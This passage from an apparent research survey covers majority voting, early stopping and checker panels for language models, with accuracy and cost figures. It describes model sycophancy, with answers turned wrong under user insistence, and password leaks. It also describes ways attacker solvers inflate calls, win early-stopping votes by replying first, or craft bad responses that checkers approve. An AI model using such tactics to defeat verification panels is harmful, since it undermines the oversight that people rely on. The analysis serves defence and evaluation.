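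One longer run of the best solver is another useful baseline. Bertalanič and Fortuna gave a single solver ten times the usual output limit and told it to check its work. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen scored 66.7 per cent with 619 tokens per question, while debate scored 60.7 per cent with 17,401. But the instruction lowered Ministral's accuracy on GSM-Hard from 24.7 to 18.7 per cent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar advantage for single models at equal reasoning budgets on questions that require combining several facts.

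Other baselines are sometimes harder to beat than repeated sampling. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B on predictions from clinical notes. Repeated sampling used about 19,000 tokens per note and barely improved on a single run of 1,900 tokens. A majority-voting panel used 6,300 tokens and came within 1.7 points of the best method tested. The repeated samples all came from the same prompt, which probably limited how much they differed.

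### How many votes are enough

In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) study majority voting over one model's repeated answers to the same question as the number of votes grows without limit. Accuracy approaches a limit, as it does with the shared-cause floor. Here the limit is the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. They estimated it from at least 80 responses per question. The table shows results for three of their eleven models on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

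| Model | AIME 2025, one answer | AIME 2025, limit | GPQA-Diamond, one answer | GPQA-Diamond, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 64.3% | 83.3% | 65.8% | 72.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4% | 90.0% | 64.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 85.8% | 90.0% | 72.0% | 73.2% |

Phi-4-reasoning's results on individual AIME problems show that majority voting depends on how the wrong answers are distributed as well as on how many answers are correct. On one problem, only 48 of its 160 answers were correct, but the correct answer won because the wrong ones were scattered. On another, 45 were correct, but more answers agreed on 60671, which was wrong. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a range check could have removed that answer before the count. On a third problem, none of the 160 answers was correct, and more votes would not have helped.

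Komiyama and colleagues prove that the number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the shares of the two most common answers. A gap half as large therefore requires about four times as many votes.

Panels of different models also reach a point where further members add little accuracy. In *EMS*, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 64.20 per cent with five models to 67.45 with seven, 68.69 with nine, 69.52 with eleven and 69.81 with thirteen. Adding members after clean accuracy has levelled off may still help defence, because a larger panel can withstand more bad votes.

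A weaker model can raise the limit if it does better than the stronger one on some problems. A mixture of GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-reasoning reached 93.3 per cent on AIME 2025, one problem more than GPT-OSS-20B alone. But weights that work well on one set of questions don't always work well on another. Komiyama and colleagues chose weights for 165 combinations of three models on AIME 2024 and tested them on AIME 2025. The mixture matched or beat its best member in 106 cases and did worse in the other 59.

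More votes also help less when a task takes many steps. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) explains that an early mistake, such as searching for the wrong person, can send the whole run in the wrong direction. If many runs make that mistake, voting cannot correct it.

### Stopping before everyone has voted

A panel of nine can stop as soon as one answer has five votes, because the remaining four cannot change the result. In *EMS*, stopping at that point and asking the models with the best records first reduced the average number of calls from 9 to 6.10 without changing accuracy. Most of the reduction came from stopping early, since asking the models in random order under the same rule took 6.52 calls. Always asking five random models used fewer calls but lowered average accuracy to 84.37 per cent.

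An attacker can increase the number of calls this procedure makes without changing the result. A panel of five solvers, each with an accuracy of 0.80, needs 3.63 calls on average when each question has two possible answers. If the first solver is an attacker that always votes for the wrong answer, the average rises to 4.34.

Early stopping also leaves the final margin unknown. Five votes for the same answer might have been followed by four against it, leaving a margin of one. A builder who requires a larger margin has to keep collecting votes until the remaining ones can no longer reduce the lead below that margin.

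Komiyama and colleagues use a statistical rule that often stops sampling sooner, once there is enough evidence that the leading answer is the model's most common one. With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH500, the rule needed an average of three samples to match the accuracy of a fixed ten samples, and about ten to match a fixed hundred.

That rule suits repeated samples of an honest model, but it can remove a panel's protection. Suppose three of nine solvers are attackers that all return 308, and the six honest ones all return 408. A full vote would choose 408 by six to three. If the program instead stops as soon as any answer has three votes, and the solvers vote in a random order, 308 wins on about 12 per cent of questions because all three attackers vote before the third honest solver. If the program counts answers as they arrive, the attackers can win every time by replying first.

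### Choosing the number of checkers

In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, one model proposes a response and *n* solvers vote on whether to accept it. If fewer than *k* approve, the model writes another. Watts and Sokol show how the builder can choose both *n* and *k* from a small pilot test.

Let *b* be the share of proposed responses that are bad, and let *P*_g and *P*_b be the probabilities that a good and a bad response receive at least *k* approvals. If a check costs *c* times as much as a proposal, the failure rate *F* and the average cost *C* of an accepted response are

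$$F=\frac{bP_b}{bP_b+(1-b)P_g},\qquad C=\frac{1+nc}{bP_b+(1-b)P_g}.$$

The builder calculates both for many combinations of *n* and *k*, then takes the cheapest one that meets the target failure rate.

One of their tests concerned sycophancy. GPT-4o mini almost always solved a mathematics problem correctly at first, but gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials after a user insisted on one. The checkers were copies of the same model that saw the problem and the final answer, but not the user's insistence. They approved 72.9 per cent of correct answers and 20.6 per cent of wrong ones, and each check cost 0.293 times as much as a proposal. The formulas give these results for six checkers:

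| Approvals required | Failure rate | Cost compared with no checking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.4% | 6.5 times |
| 4 | 3.7% | 8.8 times |
| 5 | 0.6% | 14.9 times |

In a trial with 1,000 accepted answers, the failure rate was 15.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 13.4 to 17.8), at 6.61 times the cost. Watts and Sokol report requiring four approvals in this trial, but their predictions and the share of answers accepted both match a requirement of three. In another trial, checkers reduced the rate at which GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed a password from 22 to 3.2 per cent (interval 2.3 to 4.5).

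The simple formula is optimistic because it treats all bad responses as equally easy to detect. A strict panel rejects the obvious ones, so most that pass are convincing. When Watts and Sokol allowed for this in the mathematics test, the extra cost of reducing failures tenfold rose from 3.8 to 9.9 times the cost of a proposal. They also estimate that about 109 times the cost would reduce failures to one in a trillion, but this extrapolates very far from 100 responses to a single problem.

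The proof that failures can become arbitrarily rare requires checkers to approve at least one good response more often than any bad one. An attacker breaks this condition by finding a bad response that checkers approve more often than every good one. Both trials used one fixed attack, so they do not show how hard such a response would be to find.

### How old the tested models are

Most experiments with attackers used models well behind the frontier of late 2026.

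| Work | Models on the panels |
|---|---|
| Watts and Sokol | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o mini |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B |
| *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* | Mainly Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b |
| *The Consensus Trap* | Llama 3.3 and 4, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, Mistral |
| Berdoz and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B |
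| *MADBench* | Mostly GPT-4o, with one comparison that included GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and small Qwen models, with one test of GPT-5.6 Sol |

Much of the evidence comes from models one to two years older than GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra is newer still. Nananukul and Kejriwal date the release of Llama 3.1 to July 2024, gpt-oss to August 2025 and GPT-5.6 Luna to July 2026. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) attacks eighteen models, including some from the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 series, both singly and in debates. But no known study tests an adaptive attacker against a plain majority vote among models this recent.

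The accuracy figures are the least likely to hold for newer models. If honest solvers are right with probability 0.99 instead of 0.80, a panel of five with two attackers scores 0.970 instead of 0.512. Newer models may also be harder to persuade, as the GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra results in *MADBench* suggest. But an attacker can use a newer model too. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* used GPT-5.6 Luna to construct its attacks, whereas many older experiments used small models with fixed instructions.

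It is also unclear whether the errors of newer models are more or less correlated than those of older ones. Easy benchmarks cannot be used to measure this, because solvers that make no mistakes have no errors to compare. A builder testing models as strong as GPT-5.6 Sol therefore needs questions hard enough that the models get some wrong.
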